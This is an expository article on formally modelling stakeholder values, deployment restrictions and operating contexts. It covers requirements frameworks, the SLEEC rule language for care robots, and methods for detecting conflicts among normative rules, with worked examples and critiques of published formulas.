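# Formal models of stakeholder values, deployment restrictions and operating contexts

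## What is modelled besides the technical system

Formal methods describe a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that people can prove claims about the system or have a computer check them. Engineers routinely use them to design integrated circuits. They have also used them to find software bugs and security holes (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). Most of this work models a technical object, such as a chip or a program.

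A robot in a care home works with residents and staff who want certain things protected, under limits set by a manufacturer or regulator, and in buildings and routines that its designers may never have seen. Researchers have also tried to include these matters in formal models. A socio-technical parameter is a stakeholder value, restriction or description of context that is included in a formal model alongside the technical system. The usual definitions allow this. For example, *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2019) counts the environment, along with software and hardware, among the things a formal language can describe.

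### A specification and a proof about it

Imagine a care robot that carries medicines in a drawer with an electronic lock. Its software has to obey one rule: the drawer may be open only within 30 seconds of someone entering a valid code. Let *t* be the number of seconds since the last valid code. The rule then becomes

always (open → *t* < 30)

or in words, "at every moment, if the drawer is open, *t* is below 30". This formula is a small formal specification. It states what the system must do, and it has only one reading.

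Suppose the software reacts to two events. When someone enters a valid code, it opens the drawer and sets *t* to 0. When a second passes, it adds 1 to *t* and, if *t* has reached 30, closes the drawer and keeps it closed until the next valid code. The rule holds at the start because the drawer is closed, and it holds after a valid code because *t* is 0. After a second passes, it holds because either *t* is still below 30 or the drawer is closed. No other event changes *t* or the state of the drawer, so no sequence of events can break the rule. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many sequences to try.

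The proof gives certainty only about a description with two variables and two events. If the bolt jams, the software will register the drawer as closed while it is open. Gleirscher and colleagues recall an old dispute in which the philosopher James Fetzer doubted that verifying a model of a program could yield any knowledge about how dependable the running program is. One need not go that far, because a proof applies to the real system to the extent that the description matches it, but someone has to find out how closely it does. The proof also doesn't show whether the person who typed the code was supposed to have it.

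### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the structure of this gap in the 1990s, most fully in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* collects their definitions. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to a project, and the machine is the computer-based thing that the project will connect to it. Some statements describe the environment as it would be without the machine, or in spite of it. Others describe it as people would like it to be because of the machine. From this come three kinds of statement:

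- A **requirement** (R) states what should hold in the world once the system is in use.
- A **domain assumption** (D) states something about people or surroundings that the designers take to be true whatever the machine does.
- A **specification** (S) states what the machine itself must do, in terms of what it can sense and control.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, treats a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that lets a programmer build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. Requirements proper belong entirely to the environment. Zave makes the same point in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, writing that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

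A single condition ties the three together:

D, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from D and S taken together. Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, a paper that Jackson and Zave co-wrote, condensed the framework for a wider audience. For the medicine drawer, the pieces might look like this:

- R: only authorised staff take medicine from the drawer.
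- D1: nobody can take medicine out while the drawer is closed.
- D2: only authorised staff enter valid codes.
- D3: whoever enters the code is the one who takes the medicine.
- S: the drawer is open only within 30 seconds of a valid code.

Suppose somebody takes medicine. The drawer must be open (D1), so somebody entered a valid code less than 30 seconds ago (S). That person is authorised (D2) and is the one taking the medicine (D3), so R holds.

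Suppose a night nurse with too many rooms to cover gives her code to a cleaner. The robot opens the drawer for the cleaner and closes it on time. The software still meets S, so it has no bug, and the derivation is still valid, but D2 is false and an unauthorised person has the medicine. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes the same failure with passwords, in which a system that works in an office may fail entirely in a care home whose residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them.

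In the textbook version of an aviation case, which Easterbrook takes from Jackson, an aircraft should be able to engage reverse thrust only while moving on the runway. The software cannot sense this directly, so the specification refers to pulses from sensors on the wheels. To show that the specification meets the requirement, one must assume that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the touchdown, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook considers the late braking a major factor among several. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from the false assumption.

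Van Lamsweerde also shows how designers can look for such assumptions beforehand. His example is a car handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. Software cannot detect that intention directly, so the design relies on three links: a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, pressing the accelerator raises the engine speed, and the software releases the brake when the engine speed rises. Designers negate each link and search for circumstances that would make the negation true. For example, air conditioning raises the engine speed without anyone pressing the accelerator, so the brake could release by itself on a hot day. The designers can then add an exception or replace the engine-speed signal with a button.

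He adds two refinements that matter when the model includes people. First, the statements on the left of the condition must be consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction, including R. Second, assumptions about people differ from assumptions about physics. He calls "Nurses keep their codes to themselves" an expectation, meaning that it prescribes behaviour the machine cannot enforce. Someone else has to ensure that behaviour, for instance by writing a procedure and getting staff to follow it.

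### Verification and validation

Easterbrook uses the same three letters to distinguish verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification means checking that a design solves the stated problem, which requires that the program satisfies S and that S and D together entail R. Validation means checking that the stated problem is the real one, which requires that the designers have found all the relevant requirements and understood the relevant facts about the domain.

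If the descriptions are precise enough, verification questions have objective answers that a computer could in principle find. Easterbrook remarks that in practice people usually check the entailment by hand, if at all. Validation always involves judgement, because people may disagree about what ward staff really do or what residents really want. Jones and Thomas (2020) consider formal methods essential for high-quality software, but in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* they still call it "a huge challenge" to argue that a specification meets its users' needs.

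Pullum writes in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that these definitions stay the same when a system contains AI. The evidence changes, however. Berry (2021) considers AI systems that imitate human performance. Developers judge these systems against answers supplied by humans, using measures such as precision (how many of the system's hits are right) and recall (how many of the right answers it finds). Whether such a system satisfies its specification is therefore an empirical question rather than a logical one. If the care robot opened its drawer on recognising a nurse's face, a proof like the one above could still cover the timer, but the maker's evidence for the face recognition would be an error rate measured on some collection of faces.

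That collection is a source of assumptions. Heyn, Mao and colleagues observe that developers often leave assumptions about the operating context implicit in the design, for example in the training data. Training on faces photographed by daylight adds an unwritten D that the ward will be similarly lit at three in the morning. Heyn and colleagues conclude that developers can test a system against changes of context only after someone has made the expected context explicit.

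### Technology, people and institutions

Much of D concerns people and their rules, and the larger whole that includes them can be called a sociotechnical system. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) draws on earlier philosophy of technology to describe such a system as having three building blocks: technologies, human agents and institutions. "Institutions" here means social rules, not organisations, and these may be formal, like a law, or informal, like a habit on a ward. For AI, van de Poel has proposed two more: artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings by themselves, and technical rules, which govern how these agents interact.

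Their main example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Measures of fairness conflict, and even choosing one requires knowing who could suffer from a wrong decision. If the algorithm satisfies a well-chosen measure, the fairness of the system still depends on whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. In Zave and Jackson's terms, "people receive fair decisions" is R, the fairness measure is part of S, and the conduct of officials and appeal bodies belongs to D, which people usually leave out when they talk about a "fair algorithm".

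The example also shows a difficulty with the scheme. A domain assumption should be true whatever the machine does, but people change their behaviour in response to the machine. Officials may stop checking cases once an algorithm ranks them. The nurse may have shared her code because a drawer that shuts after 30 seconds was slowing everyone down. Easterbrook argues more generally that delivering a system changes the problem it was meant to solve. Installing a system can therefore make an assumption about people false within a month, even if it was accurate on the day of the survey.

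### Where values, restrictions and contexts fit

The robot can illustrate four terms that need to be distinguished. A **value** is something that stakeholders (the people with an interest in the system or exposed to its effects) consider worth protecting or promoting, such as residents' safety or autonomy. A **norm** is a rule that makes something obligatory, permitted or forbidden in given circumstances, such as "staff must record every dose". A **deployment restriction** limits who may use a system, where, for what purpose or under what conditions, such as "use this robot only where a nurse is on duty". The **operating context** is the physical and social conditions in which people use the system. For example, one nurse covers forty rooms at night on this floor.

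Values, norms, restrictions and descriptions of the context differ in whether and how people can break them. People can serve a value such as autonomy better or worse, but they never finish complying with it. A member of staff who skips the record has broken the norm. A manager who sends the robot to a building without a nurse has broken the restriction, even if the robot then does everything right. "One nurse covers forty rooms" describes the context, so it can be true or false but cannot be broken.

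Zave and Jackson's formula has no separate letter for values or restrictions. The placement that follows extends their scheme, and none of the authors named so far proposed it. Values supply R: residents' safety is the reason for wanting only authorised staff at the drawer. (A value seldom arrives in a form that anyone can check, and turning it into a requirement takes work of its own.) Norms can enter in two ways, as demands on the robot's conduct or as expectations about staff. The operating context supplies D. A deployment restriction acts on something else, namely the range of situations for which anybody has to make the argument. Call that set of contexts C, and write D*c* for what is true in context *c*. The condition becomes:

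for every *c* in C: D*c*, S ⊢ R

The context has to include the user and the purpose, since many restrictions concern who uses a system and why, more than where. Makers of automated vehicles use a related concept, the operational design domain, which is the set of operating conditions they designed a system for.

Let C contain a hospital ward where each nurse keeps a personal code secret, and a care home where the whole shift shares one code that the residents also know. The condition holds for the ward but not for the home. To make it hold throughout C, the maker can change S, say by adding a badge reader, the stakeholders can accept a weaker R, the home can change its habits so that D becomes true there, or the maker can exclude such homes from C. Easterbrook comes close to this last option when he notes that designers who rely on an assumption they know people may violate are deliberately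 restricting the contexts in which a system should be used.

Narrowing C takes little work because the software stays the same, but the restriction can be weak for the same reason. If a robot can detect that it is in an excluded location, it can be programmed not to run there, and the restriction becomes part of S. Usually, though, the robot cannot detect what matters, such as who knows the code. The restriction is then a rule for people, and the claim that they will follow it is another assumption about the world.

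Some rules could be modelled in either C or R. "Nobody may use the robot's camera to monitor staff" could be a restriction that removes a purpose from C, or a requirement that follows from the value of privacy. If monitoring lies outside C, the maker has nothing to prove about it, but if the rule is part of R, the maker has to design the robot so that monitoring does not happen.

### The same parts as inputs to a verifier

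Seshia and colleagues describe verification in terms of a verifier that takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to check. The verifier reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, usually gives a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation. They write S for the system model, which describes what the machine does, whereas Zave and Jackson use S for a statement of what the machine must do. The environment model corresponds to Zave and Jackson's D, and the property can be their S or R, depending on how much of the world the environment model includes. If the model includes only codes and seconds, a verifier can check the timer. To check that only authorised staff take medicine, it needs a model that includes nurses, cleaners and the ways in which codes travel between them.

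An environment that includes people is hard to model. For devices with a clean interface, engineers can let the environment do anything within stated limits, even things that would never happen, and prove that the property holds in every case. This tends to work badly with people. If the model lets anyone on a hospital ward type any code at any time, the verifier will report a failure in which a visitor guesses the right code at the first attempt. Seshia and colleagues expect the method to produce too many such spurious reports to be useful. They add that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that the model should contain.

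They propose that designers look for assumptions that are sufficient to guarantee the property and that the system can monitor while it runs, so that it can warn an operator when one fails. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, though designers may have to accept stronger ones that a machine can observe and a person can understand. By 2017 they had shown this to be feasible only in simple cases. In the medicine drawer example, the robot cannot observe that a nurse has told a cleaner her code. At best, the robots in a building could flag the same code being used on two floors within a minute.

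## From stated values to requirements that can be checked

Nobody can check a program against the sentence "the robot should respect residents' autonomy". Someone first has to find out what the people concerned want protected, which requirements engineers call elicitation, and then restate it in terms of things the robot can observe and do. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for this. Its running example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. ALMI fetches ingredients and gives reminders while the person cooks pasta, and it calls for help after a fall or a fire. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define these tasks.

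### From autonomy to a rule about falls

The developers begin by listing the robot's capabilities. Some are events, which happen at an instant, such as detecting a person on the floor or calling emergency support. Others are measures, which the robot can read at any time, such as whether the user is busy. The list comes first because it affects which principles matter. For example, a camera raises questions of privacy, and a robot that can tell when someone is unwell should be able to call for help.

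Next, a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users identifies the relevant principles. They can draw on international recommendations, laws, professional codes, religious doctrine and custom. For a fall, the principles include avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. The group then chooses a proxy for each principle, which is an observable condition that can stand in for it. The proxy for autonomy is whether the person assents to the call. The fourth step maps the proxy to a capability. The robot can detect a fall and make a call without knowing whether the person agrees, so the developers have to add a measure, *humanAssents*, which relies on voice recognition.

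Finally the group writes the rule, in a restricted language called SLEEC after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it can express. In ordinary English the rule reads:

> When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

The proxy for autonomy, *humanAssents*, can only be true or false, so it is false both when a person says "leave me alone" and when an unconscious person says nothing. The rule therefore forbids the call when the person needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues show that an automated check can expose this flaw. Their repair forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then be able to detect whether the person is responsive, which it could do by asking "Are you okay?" and using a deep-learning system to look for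 a response.

The new measure relies on its own domain assumption, that anyone who responds is fit to refuse. Someone confused by a blow to the head might tell the robot to go away and be counted as responsive, so the robot would not make the call. Calinescu and colleagues also shorten the prohibition to one minute to avoid a conflict with a rule about smoke alarms. Under the revised rules, nothing prevents a call after that minute, even if the person was lucid when they refused. People could reasonably disagree about whether this still respects autonomy.

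The elicitation steps come from *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022), where Townsend, Paterson and colleagues called their account only a first attempt. Calinescu and colleagues add that the project should end if the group can't find a stable combination of capabilities and rules, and they count ending it for this reason as a good outcome. They use ALMI as an illustration and do not compare its rules with rules written another way.

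### Values, norms and design requirements

Choosing assent as the proxy for autonomy involves two decisions, which van de Poel (2024) distinguishes in *Design for values*. Conceptualising a value means saying what it is, largely independently of any setting. Specifying it means translating it into norms and design requirements for a particular setting.

His example is the privacy of personal data in an e-health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously where it can, and delete it after some time. If privacy means control, users must be able to decide who sees which data and change their minds later, which requires an interface and a database of their decisions. If privacy means that data flow only in ways that fit the social setting, designers have to establish the norms of that setting beforehand and build them into the app. For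 example, a doctor may see a diagnosis but an employer may not. An app that keeps named records for years with the user's permission could pass a test for control and fail a test for secrecy, so someone has to choose a conception of privacy before the app can be tested for it.

In 2013, van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers can work down from values, or start from an existing requirement and ask which norm or value it serves. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farming technology project IoF2020, uses autonomy as an example. One norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions, which leads to three design requirements: always show the available options, give information about them, and set out their pros and cons.

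The requirements "follow" from the norm only loosely, since the guide says that the relationship between the layers is not deductive. A designer could accept the norm and reject the requirements without contradiction, for instance on the grounds that a tired user who faces twenty options will click on the first. So a values hierarchy records reasons for the requirements, which others can dispute, but does not prove them. Van de Poel notes that stakeholders may agree on a set of requirements while disagreeing about the values behind them. He also warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of whoever had the most power.

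### Goal models

Goal models use logic for the later steps from values to requirements. Many of them derive from KAOS, a method that van Lamsweerde and others developed in the 1990s. A goal is a condition that the system should bring about (an "achieve" goal) or keep true (a "maintain" goal). The modeller splits each goal into subgoals until each one can be assigned to a single agent, which may be a program, a device or a person. For the medicine drawer, "Only authorised staff take medicine" is a maintain goal. Its subgoals include closing the drawer on time, which is assigned to the software, and keeping the codes secret, which is assigned to the nurses.

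Each split makes a checkable claim of the same form as D, S ⊢ R, with the higher goal in place of R. Modellers also search for obstacles to a goal, as van Lamsweerde did with the handbrake. But the logic starts at the first goal precise enough to write as a formula. People still have to use judgement to get from "autonomy" to that goal, as in a values hierarchy.

### A consent formula that forbids nothing

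Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, try to cover every step from stated values to checkable requirements in one model. They enter values as normative goals, alongside functional goals, which describe what the system is for, and adaptation goals, which describe how it should adjust when circumstances change. Each normative goal has fields for the legal or ethical source, the principle, the proxy, the triggering events, and a definition in both prose and a formula. Software translates the goals and the tasks under them into SLEEC rules and checks those rules for conflicts.

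They apply this to a body sensor network, a set of sensors and a central hub that watch a patient's vital signs for emergencies. Patients can consent to full or partial monitoring. The goal "Vital Signs Consent" has autonomy as its principle and assent or consent as its proxy. Its prose definition is "Restrict monitoring to patient-authorized vital signs only". The formula is:

∀*s* ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ *s* ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(*s*)

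In words, for every sensor *s*, if consent is full and the patient has not authorised *s*, the system does not monitor *s*.

Suppose a system has sensors for heart rate, temperature and blood pressure, and the patient allows only heart rate. Consent is partial, so "ConsentStatus = Full" is false, which makes the whole "if" part false. An implication with a false "if" part is always true, so the system can keep recording blood pressure and still satisfy the formula. It can also record all three signs from a patient who has refused everything. If full consent means that the patient has authorised every sensor, the formula restricts nothing in that case either, because no sensor is unauthorised.

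The prose calls for a simpler formula, without the consent status:

always, ∀*s* ∈ Sensors: *s* ∉ AuthorizedSensors ⇒ ¬Monitor(*s*)

| Consent | Sensors the patient authorises | Published formula forbids monitoring of | Corrected formula forbids monitoring of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | all three | nothing | nothing |
| Partial | heart rate | nothing | temperature, blood pressure |
| None | none | nothing | all three |

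The correction needs a rule that links consent status to the set of permitted sensors. Full consent permits every sensor, partial consent permits only those the patient chose, and no consent permits none. Without this rule, the system could record a refusal and still use the previously permitted sensors. The form also combines two goals under "achieve". That class suits obtaining consent once, but respecting consent afterwards is a "maintain" goal, as the word "always" indicates.

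The error may not have affected the rest of the analysis, because the model has separate tasks for partial consent and the published templates for translating goals into rules use a goal's condition and events but leave out its formula. This omission also means that the conflict checker could not have caught the error. Including the formula would not have helped, since a formula that forbids nothing cannot conflict with anything. A person can find such errors by checking which cases the formula rules out.

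Silva Junior and colleagues tested the method in one session with two experts in requirements engineering and the engineer of the sensor network. No patient took part. The checker had found a conflict that arises when a patient moves to partial consent while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed to anonymise the data, change how the system transmits them, and remove the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

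Under this settlement, the sensors keep taking measurements that the patient no longer permits. That violates the corrected formula, unless "monitor" now means something like "transmit readings that identify the patient". In van de Poel's terms, the group replaced privacy as control with privacy as secrecy. The design may be sensible, and the model exposed the conflict before anyone built the system. But the patient had withdrawn consent to monitoring, and three engineers decided what would count as respecting that withdrawal.

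### Value-based engineering and a telemedicine start-up

In 2021, the engineers' association IEEE published Standard 7000, a model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. Sarah Spiekermann was the main author of the initial drafts. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes a method developed alongside the standard. The method starts with a core value, such as equality, identifies "value qualities" that show the value in practice, such as the inclusion of poor patients, and derives requirements from each quality. A numbered register records these links, the stakeholders' disagreements and the names of the executives who endorsed the priorities.

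Spiekermann and Winkler tried the method on a start-up that planned medical consultations by video. Its doctors would make a first diagnosis and refer patients to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. The business plan listed 12 values, including efficiency and convenience. Representatives of the stakeholders then answered three questions, each drawn from a school of ethics: what consequences the service could have for everyone it affects, what it could do to people's character, and which of the values they would want protected as a universal law. Their answers yielded 253 positive and 214 negative effects on values. Sorting these into 14 clusters took several days and relied mainly on counting recurring names of values, although the researchers warn that counting can hide an essential value that few people mention.

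Very little of this becomes formal. None of the five sample requirements under equality is technical. To fulfil its mission, the company would have to find specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price, which no property of the software can guarantee. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the availability of such specialists is a domain assumption. A requirement that the doctor's screen never display a patient's insurance status would address the same value and be easy to check. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend giving each requirement a minimum threshold so that it can be tested later. The clusters, the priorities and the reasons for them remain prose. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the company to put knowledge-sharing among doctors first, but its chief executive chose equality.

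The case contains one prediction that came true. Stakeholders had warned that ranking doctors would create competition and distrust, and that the service depended on the profession's support. The chief executive did not want to hear it. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and then abandoned the ranking. This is decent evidence for asking the affected people early. It is weaker evidence that the ethical theories or the register made a difference, and it comes from the method's own developers.

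Spiekermann and Winkler concede that it is hard to prove that a finished system has achieved its values, since one user may prize a transparency that another does not notice. They suggest collecting users' narratives and experiences, and they treat the register as objective proof that the engineers meant well. But a company could keep an impeccable register for a product that treats people badly, so checking the register cannot replace checking the product. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues argue in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* that value-sensitive design, the older tradition on which this method builds, is effective at eliciting values but offers too few concrete ways to turn them into system properties. They call for values that developers can trace through the design and for evaluation of how a system behaves, but they have not yet tested their proposals.

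### Soft systems in a modelling language

In *Towards Formalising Stakeholder Context using SysML v2*, Harrison, Carlin and colleagues (2026) start from Soft Systems Methodology, which Peter Checkland developed for situations in which objectives are unclear or conflict. An analyst interviews people, draws a "rich picture" of their situation, and defines one process within it under six headings: the customers who benefit, the actors who carry out the process, the transformation it performs, the worldview that makes it meaningful, the owner who has the final say, and the outside constraints. Harrison and colleagues map each heading to an element of SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems in which a requirement can contain both a sentence and a logical constraint.

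In Harrison and colleagues' case study, a manager asks the IT department to give a new employee a software licence. The model computes the number of available licences from the total capacity and the current allocation. One requirement, that new hires get access only when a licence is available, becomes a constraint on that number. The worldview remains a text note attached to a "viewpoint", and says that new hires should have appropriate access and that someone should record availability. Another requirement says that new hires shall have the tools their job needs, but they describe no formula for it. Read literally, the two requirements conflict as soon as the licences run out, but software could detect this only if both were formal.

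The mapping makes requirements traceable, so anyone who wants to change the licence constraint can look up whose concern it serves. Harrison and colleagues also conclude that it addresses the risk of solving the wrong problem, since the context is no longer ambiguous. This doesn't follow, because they based the model on an interview with one manager. They name IT as the owner, so the worldview should be IT's, yet it comes from the manager's account. They don't include the new employee as a customer, actor or owner. A precise model makes such choices easier to see and challenge, but someone still has to do so. Harrison and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work.

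### Do people find the right values?

All of these routes depend on what the stakeholders mention at the start. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) reports a larger test of this stage, in which 71 master's students in information systems applied the same three ethical perspectives to a smart teddy bear, an app for bicycle couriers or a telemedicine platform. They produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. The question about consequences produced the most (583), many of them familiar, such as health and privacy. The question about character produced 44 of the 47 virtues.

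The students covered nearly all of the 11 themes that recur in published AI ethics guidelines, and they named many values outside them. This supports asking about a particular product rather than working from a standard list, though 113 finely sorted values will always look richer than 11 broad themes. The students' ideas also had large gaps. About half concerned the well-being of individuals, and only about a tenth concerned society. Across all three products, the students named a single environmental value, the greener city that might result if couriers used bicycles instead of cars. Later checks can't fill these gaps, because they test only the requirements people supply. The study had no group that worked without the ethical theories, so it can't show how much the theories helped. Its participants were also students rather than the patients, couriers and parents who would live with the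 products.

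## Writing norms as rules and finding where they conflict

Lawyers, ethicists, carers and engineers can each contribute sensible rules, but no robot could obey all of them at once. Once the rules have an exact meaning, a computer can search for the situations in which they conflict.

### The language

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines the SLEEC language in full. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped design it and strongly preferred its "unless" to the nested "if-then-else" of programming languages.

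A specification starts by declaring the robot's events, whose names begin with a capital letter, and its measures, whose names begin with a small one. The value of a measure can be true or false, a number, or a level on a scale such as light, moderate and strong. The rules follow. One of the rules that Calinescu and colleagues give for ALMI, the home-care robot, has only a trigger, a response and a deadline:

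> **R2:** when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes

The meal reminder also has a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces the normal response:

> **R1:** when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater

The rule about falls begins like the smoke rule:

> **R3:** when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

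Its defeater turns the duty into a ban:

> unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

The word "within" sets a deadline in a duty and a duration in a ban, so the last line means the robot must not make a call for the next four minutes. Every ban needs a time limit, because without one a single trigger would disable the action permanently. A trigger can include a condition on measures, and a duty can have a fallback, introduced by "otherwise", that applies if the robot misses the deadline.

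A rule can have several defeaters, and their order matters. In an example from Getir Yaman and colleagues, a firefighting drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees. The last defeater that is true determines what the rule requires. Above 35 degrees with a person nearby, the rule therefore requires nothing, and the drone may go on filming. The designers took the heat as a sign of fire, which they considered more important than the bystander's privacy.

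Some earlier formalisations read "p unless q" as "p or q", which loses the order of the exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a robot that must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. Under this rule, the robot must open the curtains for a highly distressed user even if the user is undressed. But the "or" reading, "the curtains open, or the user is undressed, or the user is highly distressed", allows the robot to leave them shut in that case.

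A defeater without a response is also easy to misread. Take the rule "open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed". If the user is underdressed, the rule no longer requires the robot to open the curtains, but it doesn't forbid the robot from opening them. Protecting the user's privacy requires adding a ban after "unless".

### Four faults

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the faults of a rule set through the behaviour it allows. A trace records which events happened in one possible history, when they happened, and what the measures were at each moment. Let B be the set of all traces that break none of the rules.

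- A **conflict** exists when a rule can trigger in a situation from which every continuation breaks some rule. If this happens whenever the rule triggers, the conflict is vacuous, and B contains no trace in which the rule triggers. If it happens only in certain circumstances, the conflict is situational.
- A rule is **redundant** if deleting it leaves B unchanged.
- A rule set is **insufficient** if B contains a trace in which something undesirable happens. Stakeholders have to describe the undesirable behaviour beforehand, as a "concern".
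- A rule set is **over-restrictive** if B contains no trace in which the system achieves one of its purposes, which stakeholders also have to describe.

Suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling support. The two rules are compatible, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If one of its purposes is to stay with a fallen person for half an hour, the rules are over-restrictive.

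Concerns are as easy to get wrong as rules. Feng and colleagues illustrate insufficiency with the curtain rule and a "privacy concern", but their formula for the concern describes a user who is *not* underdressed asking for the curtains to be opened. Their tool therefore reports a privacy problem when the robot opens the curtains for a dressed person. The paper later uses the same formula to represent desirable behaviour. The intended concern was presumably that the curtains open while the user is underdressed. That concern would also show that the rule is insufficient, because the rule contains no ban.

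### Two ways of checking

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a notation for describing systems as patterns of events. An event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. A rule's process waits for its trigger, then reads the measures and enforces the response. If one tock is a minute, R2's process allows at most two tocks before the call, while a four-minute ban is a process that allows only tocks until four have passed. A program called FDR explores how the processes for a pair of rules can run together. A conflict shows up as a deadlock, in which one process blocks the next tock until the robot has called and the other blocks the call.

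*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, the software for this. Engineers can later use the same translation to check a robot's design against the rules. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) demonstrates the whole sequence on a robot that helps people dress.

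Feng and colleagues' method, N-Check, considers all the rules together. It translates them into first-order logic with relational objects, in which each occurrence of an event is an object with a time attached. The curtain rule becomes:

for every request *q* made while the user is not underdressed, there is an opening *o* such that time(*q*) ≤ time(*o*) ≤ time(*q*) + 30

A satisfiability solver then searches for a set of objects that makes a list of such formulas true together. It either finds one, which is a concrete scenario, or proves that none exists. Most of the faults reduce to a single question for the solver:

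| Fault | Could there be a trace in which… | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict in rule *r* | all the rules hold and *r* triggers? | no |
| Redundancy of rule *r* | all the other rules hold and the system breaks *r*? | no |
| Over-restrictiveness | all the rules hold and the system achieves the purpose? | no |
| Insufficiency | all the rules hold and the concern occurs? | yes |

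If the answer is yes, the solver's scenario shows how the harm could happen. If the answer is no, the tool traces the proof back to the rules and highlights the words the proof depends on.

Situational conflicts don't fit this scheme, because the question is whether some past exists after which every future breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues instead search for a pattern in which bans cover the whole period when an action is due. Every match is a real conflict, but the search misses conflicts in which nothing blocks the required response itself, so there may still be a situational conflict when the tool finds none.

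Checking all the rules together can reveal faults that checking them in pairs would miss. Suppose a second rule requires the robot to signal immediately after the same curtain request, with the same exception, and a third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling. Together, these two rules make the original 30-minute rule redundant, though neither does so alone. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes instead of 20, the original rule would be needed again.

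The order of repairs also matters. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that an unresolved conflict can hide other faults. If two rules conflict whenever event A happens, no trace that satisfies all the rules contains A. The solver therefore can't find a trace in which A leads to harm, so it reports no insufficiency there, and any third rule about A looks redundant. Stakeholders who delete that third rule before resolving the conflict might lose a rule they need.

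*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) instead translates SLEEC rules into classical logic. It argues that classical logic is enough for norms already written as SLEEC rules, although the special logics many researchers have built for norms are valuable for complex norms that nobody has yet put in this form.

### A fall and a smoke alarm

ALMI's rules R2 and R3 conflict if a smoke alarm sounds within two minutes after the robot detects a person on the floor who does not assent to a call. R3 bans the call until four minutes after the detection, but R2 requires a call within two minutes after the alarm, so the robot has no permitted time to make it. If the alarm sounds three minutes after the detection, the robot can wait a minute for the ban to end and still call in time.

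These figures follow the published table of rules. In the text, Calinescu and colleagues instead describe a three-minute ban and say that the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. Neither version of the ban gives that three-minute window. With a three-minute ban, the conflict would arise only if the alarm sounded within one minute of the fall.

Their repair shortens the ban to one minute. An alarm that sounds after the fall now always leaves at least a minute in which the robot may call. But they consider only alarms that follow the fall. R2 gives the robot two minutes to call, so a person may fall after the alarm has sounded and before the robot has called:

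| When the alarm sounds | Call due by | With the four-minute ban | With the one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds before the fall, no call yet | 0:30 | conflict | conflict |
| 30 seconds before the fall, no call yet | 1:30 | conflict | robot can call after 1:00 |
| 1 minute after the fall | 3:00 | conflict | robot can call after 1:00 |
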